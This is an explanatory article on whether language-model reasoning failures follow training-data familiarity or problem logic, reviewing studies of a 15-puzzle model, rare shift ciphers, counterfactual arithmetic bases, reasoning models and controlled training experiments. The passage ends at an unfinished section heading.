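# Whether AI reasoning failures follow the training data or the logic of the problem, and why benchmark failures fade

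## What does it mean for an error to follow the training data rather than the logic?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve some problems that most people can't and fail at others that a child could do. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, while leading systems of the time still made mistakes on elementary tasks. Researchers call this uneven performance "jagged", a term also used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

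One explanation is that a model's errors depend much more on how familiar a problem is from training than on how hard its logic is. If so, a model that solves an olympiad problem may still fail a simpler problem of an unfamiliar kind. Otherwise, the strange failures may be defects with separate causes, and fixing one would not help fix the others. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how developers build and test the models.

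### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation.

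Language models learn to predict the next token from text that people have already written. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model assigns "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each guess, a separate training program works out which weights contributed to the error and adjusts them slightly to make the actual next word more probable. In this first stage, called pre-training, developers run the procedure for weeks or months on an immense collection of material from across the internet.

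Developers then adapt the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations or worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and the training program rewards the good ones. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge the outputs by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike training by imitation, it rewards the model for a right answer, whatever wording led to it.

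A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how reasoning models differ from other language models with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra working answered "a sugar cube" and invented reasons why a white cube is dark. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against each line and correctly chose the coffee bean.

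Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions with known answers. GSM8K, for instance, contains more than eight thousand school-level word problems. The usual score is the share of questions a model gets right. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions in the training data, can inflate that score. Even without contamination, the score is only an average, so two models with the same score may fail on different questions for different reasons.

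### Two hypotheses about where errors come from

A problem's logical form is the structure that determines its answer, apart from names, story and wording. "Ada has 7 pencils and gives away 3; how many are left?" has the same logical form as "A depot holds 7 turbines and ships 3; how many remain?", although turbines are a less usual subject. "Ada gave away 3 pencils and has 4 left; how many did she start with?" is still about Ada and her pencils, but its form is different because the answer comes from adding instead of subtracting.

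Logicians make the same distinction for arguments. "All mammals lay eggs; dogs are mammals; therefore dogs lay eggs" has a false premise but is valid. Replacing "lay eggs" with "breathe air" makes the premise true without affecting validity, which doesn't depend on content. People don't completely ignore content when they judge validity, however. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people more readily called an argument valid when they agreed with its conclusion, and later work that found the same bias in language models.

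The training distribution is the mix of problems, wordings and solution patterns in a model's training data, including how often each appears. A problem is out of distribution if it differs from that data in a stated respect, such as its wording, its length or the combination of steps it needs. The respect has to be stated because nearly every new problem resembles the training problems in some ways and differs from them in others. Even then, the difference can be very hard to check if the model was trained on much of the internet.

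With these terms, an experiment can contradict the explanation. The experimenter starts with a problem and writes variants of it. A variant is a rewritten version with a stated relation to the original: it has the same logic, is easier, or has a different answer.

- **Logic hypothesis:** accuracy is constant across variants with the same logical form, and moves only when the logic becomes harder or easier.
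- **Distribution hypothesis:** accuracy falls as variants become less familiar, even when their logic is unchanged, and even when it is easier.

Suppose *A*(*d*, *u*) is a model's accuracy on problems of logical difficulty *d* and unfamiliarity *u*. On the logic hypothesis, *A* falls as *d* rises and does not change with *u*. On the distribution hypothesis, *A* falls as *u* rises, even when *d* is fixed. A model can be sensitive to both, so it is useful to compare how much accuracy it loses when the setting is unfamiliar with how much it loses when the problem requires an extra logical step.

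Ordinary test results are poor at separating the effects of difficulty (*d*) and unfamiliarity (*u*), because the two tend to rise together. Adding two-digit numbers is easier than adding twelve-digit numbers and also far more common in text, so a model that does well on the short sums and badly on the long ones fits both hypotheses. The informative problems are those that are high in one and low in the other, especially rare problems that are easier than the familiar ones.

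A single wrong answer also reveals little about whether a model's errors follow its training data. Ku and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour that a tester observes. A model that has the competence may still perform badly because of how a query is phrased or how the model is evaluated. An error may also be a puzzle-specific failure, caused by a feature of one question or narrow type of question, such as its spelling, an ambiguity or the required format. A distribution-bound failure appears whenever a problem departs from familiar material though its logic is no harder, so establishing one takes a pattern of errors over many problems.

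The way models are trained supports arguments for both hypotheses. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the probabilities of text. According to an analysis that Ku and colleagues describe, models should therefore do better when the correct output is a common piece of text, even in tasks where only one answer is correct and its frequency ought to be irrelevant. But a model may also predict text better by capturing what causes it. A model that has to complete enough different sums, for example, will fit them more compactly with a procedure for adding than with a list of answers. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued more broadly in a 2023 interview that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also encourages models to follow the logic, since a correct answer earns the reward however improbable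 its wording.

These arguments show that either outcome is possible, but not how far a learned procedure will generalize beyond its training examples. Even optimists about the technology have doubts about that. Mitchell, in The Yale Review, also quotes Sutskever saying in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a critic's commentary in Communications of the ACM on a set of puzzle experiments, makes the harsher claim that even reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably".

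### A small model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The distribution hypothesis is easiest to see in a model trained only on data from one known procedure. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built such a model in September 2026 to solve the 15 puzzle, which has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the aim is to put the tiles in order from 1 to 15.

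Bhatia first turned the puzzle into a language with a vocabulary of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence records one complete game. Its first 16 tokens list the starting board, square by square. Each later token names the tile that slides next, and the full stop marks a finished puzzle. The board appears only at the start, so anything that predicts the later moves correctly must take account of how the earlier moves have changed it.

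Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and had a conventional algorithm, the "teacher", solve each one. The resulting million sentences were the only training data. Bhatia then trained a GPT, a small network of the same general design as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in them. The network had not been given any human language or the rules of the game, and before training most of its moves were physically impossible. To make the trained model play, Bhatia gave it the 16 tokens of a board and let it continue the sentence, taking the most probable token at each step.

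On 3,000 random boards absent from the training data, the model reproduced the teacher's exact sequence of moves 2,996 times. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two. The sequences are long, and one of the solutions shown takes 88 moves. Memorised answers cannot account for the result, because the test boards were new and a million boards is about 0.00001 percent of the puzzle's 10,461,394,944,000 solvable arrangements.

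Bhatia then tried a board one move away from its solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. Given an already solved board, where the right continuation was an immediate full stop, it again made a few moves and then an illegal one. The model had assigned its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

This is because the training boards were scrambled at random, which almost never leaves a puzzle nearly finished. The exact odds are known because Korf and Schultze (2005), in *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, carried out the first complete search of the puzzle. Starting from the solved board, breadth-first search finds every board one move away, then every new board one move further, until none remain. This gives the smallest number of moves needed to solve each board. Kociemba's *15-Puzzle Optimal Solver* (2024) reproduces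 the count of boards at each distance, which runs from 0 to 80 moves with an average of 52.59. Adding up these counts gives the number of boards of each kind to expect in a million random draws.

| Fewest moves to the solution | Number of boards | Expected in a million random boards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (already solved) | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0000002 |
| 20 or fewer | 3,418,020 | 0.3 |
| 29 or fewer | 822,416,571 | 79 |
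| 75 or more | 1,810,925 | 0.2 |

About one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so Bhatia's million training games most likely included none that started that close. Only 41 boards lie within four moves, and someone drawing a random board every second would wait about eight thousand years, on average, to get one of them. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels where training games were plentiful, but it fell sharply on easier puzzles. A person learning the game would be expected to fail on the harder puzzles instead.

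The 15 puzzle separates difficulty from familiarity, which ordinary tests do not. Its easiest boards are among the rarest, so the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about them. If errors had depended on the number of moves needed, the one-move board would have had the lowest error rate.

Every training game ends on the solved board, where the correct next token is always the full stop. The model produced that full stop at the end of the 2,998 test games it won, after a long series of moves, but it got the same position wrong when the sentence opened with it. In both cases the model should stop because all the tiles are in place, so the logic is the same and only the preceding text differs.

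That difference also explains part of the model's confidence. The chance that a million random boards include the solved one is about one in ten million, so in practice every training sentence had a move in seventeenth place, directly after the board. A network that fits its data closely should give almost no probability to a full stop there. Within the training data, the pattern that a game always begins with a move is as reliable as any rule of the puzzle. This explains why the model made a move at all, but not why it favoured one particular wrong move so strongly. Explaining that would require examining the procedure inside the network.

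Rarity alone does not quite explain these failures, however. As the table shows, boards that need 75 moves or more are rarer than boards within 20 moves of the solution, yet Bhatia writes that the model can solve the hardest puzzles. If that holds at the very end of the scale, the model solves one kind of rare board and fails on another. A plausible reason is that an extremely hard board still looks like an ordinary scramble, with most tiles out of place, so the teacher's usual way of starting applies, whereas a nearly finished board starts with tiles already in place. Failure seems to depend on whether a board is unfamiliar in a way that affects the learned procedure, which a count of similar examples can miss.

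The experiment also undermines the common view that a model either reasons or recites. Bhatia's model generalised from a million games to nearly all of more than ten trillion boards, so it was not just reciting. But it had not learned the general solution that its record on random boards suggests. It scored 99.9 percent on three thousand tests drawn from the same source as the training data, which gave no hint of the gap. Even three million such tests would be expected to include only about one board from the region within 20 moves.

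It is uncertain how much of this applies to a commercial language model. Bhatia's network was tiny and learned one task. A large model has been trained on finished tasks, trivial cases and instructions to do nothing in many other settings, and it might apply that training to a puzzle whose easy boards it had never seen. Bhatia's network also learned only by imitation, with training that rewarded it for matching the teacher's next token rather than for solving the puzzle. Reinforcement learning would reward the solution itself, although practice on random scrambles alone would still include almost no easy boards. Finally, the network's training sentences contained no working, so it learned to produce only the next tile to slide or the full stop. A reasoning model can write out the board, compare it with the goal and find that the puzzle is already solved.

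## Do models do worse on rare versions of the same task?

Bhatia knew which boards were rare because one known procedure generated every training game. The developers of GPT-4 and its successors don't disclose their training data, so researchers testing large models instead choose a task that can be solved by following fixed steps. They find one version that is common on the internet and one that is rare, and try to make sure the steps are no harder for the rare version. The logic hypothesis predicts about the same score on both.

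In 2023, large models did much worse on rare versions of the same task. GPT-4 could decode one simple cipher most of the time but almost never a nearly identical, rarer one. Reasoning models have since closed most of the gap on such tasks, and the remaining gap is harder to interpret.

### Why a common answer should be easier to produce

The prediction Ku and colleagues describe, that models should do better when the correct output is common text, comes from an argument in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves when people use the model for something else. McCoy, Yao and colleagues compare these traces to human back pain, which some biologists blame on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

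A model that receives an encoded message has to find the most probable output given that input. Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, splits this into two factors (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate output accounts for the input. The second, the prior, is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. If a task has only one right answer, the likelihood of every wrong answer is zero, so the prior should make no difference. But a neural network only estimates the likelihood, and its estimates for wrong answers are rarely exactly zero, so the prior affects the result.

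Suppose a network estimates that the correct decoding fits the message a hundred times better than a similar but wrong sentence does. If the wrong sentence is a thousand times more probable as English, the network favors it by ten to one and produces a fluent but wrong answer. If the correct decoding is also ordinary English, the same network gets it right, even though it has learned the code no better.

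The argument also predicts that models will do better on common tasks, since more training examples should give a better estimate of the likelihood. Probable inputs should also help, but less than probable outputs, because the prior on outputs matters whenever the model is uncertain, while familiarity with an input matters only if the task draws on knowledge of that input.

McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem that training poses, however the network solves it. They don't assume that the network calculates the formula's two factors. They predict that one version of a task will be harder than another, not that a model can't do the harder one.

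### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. In rot-2, short for "rotate by 2", "time" becomes "vkog", and decoding moves each letter back two places. Rot-13 shifts letters by thirteen places. McCoy and colleagues give "time" and "emit" as examples of a common and a rarer word, which are useful to compare because they share the same four letters.

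| Word | In rot-2 | In rot-13 |
|---|---|---|
| time (common) | vkog | gvzr |
| emit (rarer) | gokv | rzvg |

The same procedure solves all four, and rot-2 takes less counting than rot-13. But people use rot-13 online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and McCoy and colleagues estimated that it is about 60 times as common as rot-2 in internet text.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked to decode 100 sentences from a news site, each encoded once with every one of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of the sentences in rot-1 (a shift of one letter), 76 percent in rot-3 and at least half in rot-13. It scored below 3 percent on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2 percent on rot-2. The three exceptions were the three most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text. Rot-1 is the textbook example, and Julius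 Caesar used rot-3. A general method for shifting letters would work on rot-2 as well as on rot-1 and rot-3, so GPT-4 had not learned one.

To test whether the probability of the answer matters, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher at rot-13 and changed the sentences. They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, then shuffled the result to make it even less probable, so the number of letters to shift stayed the same. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

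GPT-4's mistakes also seemed to come from a strong prior. The correct decoding of one rot-12 message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Ku and colleagues report a similar result for counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but 17 percent when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

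The study used eleven tasks in all. These are GPT-4's results on some of the pairs that differ in how common the task is:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32 | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | The same, with the ending "-uv" | 13% |
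| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use. Sorting numbers serves as a control for the alphabetical sorting result, because it tests whether reverse order is harder in itself. GPT-4 scored 82 percent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order. Those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse.

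The probability of the input had a smaller effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, it scored 21 percent on probable sentences and 11 percent on improbable ones.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether familiarity affects performance by building eleven counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with changed rules. These included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, chords for a retuned guitar, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

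Addition in base 9 is the easiest example to follow. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In 27 + 35, the right column is 7 + 5, which is one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base 10, the answer would be 62. The procedure is the same except that a column carries at ten instead of nine.

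A model might fail such a problem merely because it missed the instruction and went on working in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next: in base 9, 28 is followed by 30. GPT-4 passed this check at least 90 percent of the time in every base. Its accuracy on two-digit addition was very uneven:

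| Base | Answer only | With written working | With working and 16 examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

Switching to a less familiar base lowered GPT-4's accuracy on addition much more than making the sums longer did. When the model wrote out its working, it got 98.2 percent of two-digit sums in base 10 right, 87.1 percent of three-digit sums and 83.4 percent of four-digit sums. On two-digit sums in base 9, it got 38.6 percent right.

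Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 percent without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 evidently already had much of the ability it needed for base 9, but an instruction alone failed to bring it out. A gap of more than ten points remained even after further examples had begun to help less.

Outside arithmetic, the size of the drop varied a lot. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5 percent of ordinary Python programs but only 24.8 percent under the changed numbering. On logic problems, rewriting the premises to contradict common sense lowered its score only from 98.8 to 82.7 percent. In one test, Google's PaLM-2 located objects more accurately with north and south swapped than with the usual directions. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting software has an inverted vertical axis, so the swapped directions may not have been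 so unfamiliar.

They also found that problems and models that scored high under the usual rules tended to score high under the changed ones. There would be little reason for this if GPT-4 had only been reciting. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, which fits the figures better than either extreme.

An earlier study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022), found that models were more accurate on sums whose individual numbers appeared often in the training text. The GPT-3 paper had argued in 2020 that the model was not doing arithmetic from memory, because exact sums such as "NUM1 + NUM2 =" seldom appeared in its training data. But a search for copied test questions would miss the dependence found in 2022, since a sum can be new even if its numbers are common. The 2022 study covered only numerical problems and left open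 how far the effect extended to other kinds of reasoning.

### What changed with reasoning models

The figures above are for GPT-4, which is now an old model, and do not describe current models. The first clear sign of change came from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version of o1 on five of the original pairs of common and rare tasks. The model scored about the same on both tasks in each pair. On forming acronyms from second letters, it scored 99.9 percent, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4.

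When scores are that close to 100 percent, a difference may not show, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with *i*, so it had to compare later letters. The model sorted these lists substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. They also tested a rare cipher, rot-12, on improbable sentences. On probable sentences, o1 decoded rot-12 about as well as the more common rot-13, but on less probable ones it did better with rot-13.

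The probability of the answer affected accuracy even without these changes. In the cipher task, o1 scored 47 percent on the least probable sentences and 92 percent on the most probable.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length in tokens, which gave the experimenters a second measure of difficulty besides accuracy. The model used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common versions, though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs, the token counts were almost equal. Using more tokens isn't a failure, and a user who sees only the correct answer may never notice it, but it does show that those two rare versions were harder for o1.

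The improvement can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because o1 also wrote out its working, whereas the original study had asked GPT-4 for an answer with basic prompts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to write better prompts, provides a little evidence on this. One of its tests was a shift cipher with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple request to reason step by step, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 79.5 percent of the words. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, decoded 98.4 percent.

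Chen and colleagues' overall scores limit how large the gap between common and rare shifts could be. Rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13 make up 12 percent of the test, so a model that could decode only those would score at most 12 percent. Even if all of each model's errors fell on the other 22 shifts, o3-mini would average 98.2 percent on them and GPT-4o about 77 percent. Neither model depended on the three common shifts as GPT-4 had in 2023.

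This was only a partial rerun, however. Each item was a single seven-letter word, and a longer message offers more chances for a mistake. A model that gets each letter right 97 percent of the time, independently, will decode about 81 percent of seven-letter words but only 30 percent of forty-letter sentences. Chen and colleagues also chose letter strings that are common in text, so their test left out the improbable answers that gave o1 the most trouble.

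One of Chen and colleagues' results shows the risk of reading too much into any low score. When a different prompt told o3-mini to choose a strategy first, its accuracy at the same setting fell from 98.4 to 24.6 percent. They attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format. The ciphers were no rarer than before, so the failure was specific to this puzzle.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on changed rules, by describing a football penalty shoot-out and asking who had won. Each team took five shots, so the models only had to count. In the altered versions, a miss scored instead of a hit, the lowest score won, or the players shot a net into a ball. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, answered every question correctly under all seven sets of rules. The more expensive of the other models averaged 93.7 percent under normal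 rules and 84.6 percent when misses scored. The cheaper ones did better, averaging 98.8 and 95.6 percent.

The perfect scores are good evidence that these two models could follow a simple rule that contradicts ordinary football. They are weaker evidence that familiarity has stopped mattering, because the task was so easy and o1's remaining weakness appeared only on harder questions. When the prompt included three solved examples, the reasoning models averaged 99 percent under normal rules and 91 percent when misses scored. Albright and colleagues do not know why the examples lowered performance. They had drawn these questions from the half that models had found hardest, so the result is hard to compare with the first one.

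It is also uncertain whether the weaker models' errors came from habits learned from real football. Albright and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to come with less confident predictions, and they accept that some may be chance mistakes. The wrong answers could help settle this, because a model that slipped back into normal scoring would name the losing team, whereas one that miscounted would make more varied errors. Both rule changes reversed the result, but the cheaper models lost accuracy when misses scored and not when the lowest score won, which is already the rule in golf.

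*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) found that reasoning models went against common usage in a different way. The researchers wrote 200 short arguments, including some on which formal logic and everyday judgement differ. One begins with the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid in classical logic, where an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Most people would reject it because the car has nothing to do with the sum.

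The four reasoning models were nearly perfect where the two standards agreed. When the standards disagreed, the models leaned towards formal logic and almost never gave the everyday answer on arguments like the one about the car. Some ordinary models that wrote out their working came closer to everyday judgement. When told to answer as people naturally would, the reasoning models moved only part of the way towards everyday judgement.

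This counts against a simple version of the distribution hypothesis, in which a model repeats whatever most people would say, but training may still explain the result. Ozeki and colleagues suspect the cause is the later stages of training, which concentrate on mathematics and other formal subjects. If so, those stages made textbook logic the familiar pattern, and the models apply it even where a reader would expect something else. The researchers based the "everyday" labels on the linguistic literature and the judgement of annotators trained in logic, and have yet to check them against a large sample of ordinary people.

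All three 2026 studies mainly used models from 2024 and 2025 or openly available ones, so they don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do on harder versions of these tasks.

### Are the rare versions really no harder?

The inference depends on the two versions being equally difficult, and some pairs are less well matched than they look. Finding the second letter of a word takes slightly more work than finding the first. With rot-13, unlike other shifts, moving forwards or backwards gives the same result because thirteen is half of twenty-six, so a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

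These differences can't explain the main results. Rot-1 and rot-3 lack the advantage of rot-13, but GPT-4 did well on both while failing on rot-2, which lies between them. If GPT-4 struggled in base 9 because the sums are longer, it should have done worse in base 8, but it did far better. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 has five more digits. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11.

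The variants of Pig Latin are even more alike. They differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel, such as "-way" or "-hay", and no ending seems logically harder than another. McCoy and colleagues counted how often four of these variants appear in a collection of web text and found that GPT-4's encoding accuracy rose with their frequency, from 23 to 42 percent.

Difficulty also depends partly on the method used. Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician who remembers the tune as a pattern of intervals can start from any note. Another might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The unusual key is harder for the second musician, but only because of how they learned the tune. People may also do worse at arithmetic in base 9 if they have to hurry. Since people can also show a gap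 between common and rare versions, the size of the gap and whether it persists when there is time to work matter more than whether it exists.

The frequency estimates are also uncertain, because McCoy and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training data and counted examples in public collections of web text instead. In one of these, C4, rot-13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with rot-1 and rot-3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. That is plausible, but when nobody can check the data, an explanation based on frequency can easily be adjusted to fit a result that seems to contradict it.

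Even a perfect correlation between how common a cipher is and how well GPT-4 decodes it would not show why. GPT-4 might have memorised the encoded forms of common words in the popular ciphers, learned a separate, better-practised procedure for each of those ciphers, or decoded the letters roughly and filled in the rest with likely English. The fluent wrong answers suggest the last of these, but the likelihood of the English sentences can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 scored very differently on rot-2 and rot-3 when the correct sentences were the same.

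Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a prior directly. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, so any consistent preference must come from the model. All three models showed such a preference. Google's two Gemma models favoured a few small shifts, and the larger one strongly preferred a single shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher. Meta's Llama model spread its guesses more widely.

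These preferences do not simply match the web counts, in which rot-13 dominates. The model in this experiment also had to guess an unknown shift, whereas McCoy and colleagues had told GPT-4 which shift to use. A model could be biased when it guesses and still follow an explicit instruction. To find out whether frequency itself causes the errors, an experimenter has to control and vary what goes into the training data.

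## What happens when the training data is fully known?

An experimenter who generates all of a model's training data knows exactly which problems are out of distribution. Bhatia had this control over the 15-puzzle network. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used it more systematically, with a miniature language called DataAlchemy that let the experimenters make a problem unfamiliar in one respect at a time.

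In one controlled study, models scored perfectly on the problems they had practised but failed almost completely on closely related ones, including some that were easier. Models did better in other controlled experiments, especially when they learned from rewards as well as imitation.

### One change at a time

Every problem in DataAlchemy is a string of letters followed by instructions for changing it. "Rotate" applies the rot-13 cipher to each letter, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. To rotate and then shift APPL, the model writes NCCY as its working and CCYN as its answer. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks, usually with about 68,000 weights, from scratch on the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. Their strictest measure required both the working and the answer to be right.

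Zhao and colleagues found that a model scored 100 percent on a pair of instructions it had practised. They then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, which was to rotate twice, meaning to apply rot-13 two times. It got at most 1 percent right. The problem should be easy, because applying rot-13 twice restores the original string. The model did the first step correctly and then followed a routine from its training. In one example, a model trained only to rotate and then shift was told to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted that to get HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP.

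Some correct answers came from the wrong procedure. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order could correctly answer questions about the other even when its working was wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore added an instruction to reverse the string, because reversing before a shift gives a different result from reversing after it. Models trained on one order of shifting and reversing scored zero on the other.

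Length mattered just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. When asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, keeping to the usual four letters. Models trained on two-step problems also failed on one-step problems, and one of them padded its working to the usual length. Errors accumulating over a long calculation can't explain the failures on shorter strings and fewer steps.

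Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols. This is their least convincing test, because deleting a letter or an instruction changes the problem as well as its wording.

Some of the other failures were unavoidable. Training only on "shift" gives no information about what "rotate" means, so a person would fail too. The test on the fourth pair is fairer because the training had covered both instructions. But the model still had only three pairs to generalise from, and it could fit them as three separate routines.

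Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error to expect on new problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term for the limited sample

Here *B* is the largest possible error on a single problem, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. When the test uses a pair of instructions missing from training, the two distributions don't overlap, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, which is more than the largest possible error. The theorem is therefore consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them, since a model that had learned both instructions perfectly would also satisfy it.

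### A repair with very few examples

Zhao and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. In one version, they trained a model to rotate twice, then fine-tuned it on data that included some problems with two shifts. A share of 0.00015 was enough for the model to generalise quickly to two-shift problems. If that is a share of the full set of four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. Larger models needed less training to generalise.

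Zhao and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning "a patch, not a panacea". In their view, it slightly enlarges the region the model has practised, but the model still lacks any abstract ability to reason. Another of their repairs, fine-tuning models on unfamiliar strings, supports this view. Accuracy recovered quickly when the new examples closely resembled the test strings, but stayed at its lowest level when the two differed by three edits.

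About 70 examples cannot contain the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings, so the model had to learn a rule for that type of problem to get the rest right. The repair also needed few examples, much as 16 worked sums in a prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 by about fifty points. Testing whether the model learned anything more general requires a third type of problem, left out of both the original training and the repair, because the model's score on the repaired type would rise either way.

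### Multiplication and its parts

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on a much larger model, GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering most of the possible products up to a certain size, so they knew what it had practised but not what it had seen in pre-training. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out each step of long multiplication did not fix this, and neither did a $50,000 training run that continued long after its scores had levelled off.

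Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into steps to see what the correct answers had in common. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, the first step is to work out 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The calculations for 7 × 19 and 7 × 89 begin with the same step. They counted how often each step appeared in the training data together with all the steps leading up to it. Sequences from problems GPT-3 got right appeared much more often in the training data than sequences from problems it got wrong.

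They concluded that the model was matching fragments of earlier calculations instead of following a general method. Its written steps were further evidence of this. When it multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from its training, 82.3 percent of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps.

However, the counts show a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. Larger products need more steps, and Dziri and colleagues prove that small errors at each step compound, as they do over the letters of a long coded message. Both hypotheses therefore predict more errors on larger products, so these errors are weaker evidence for the distribution hypothesis than DataAlchemy's failures on shorter strings.

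### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

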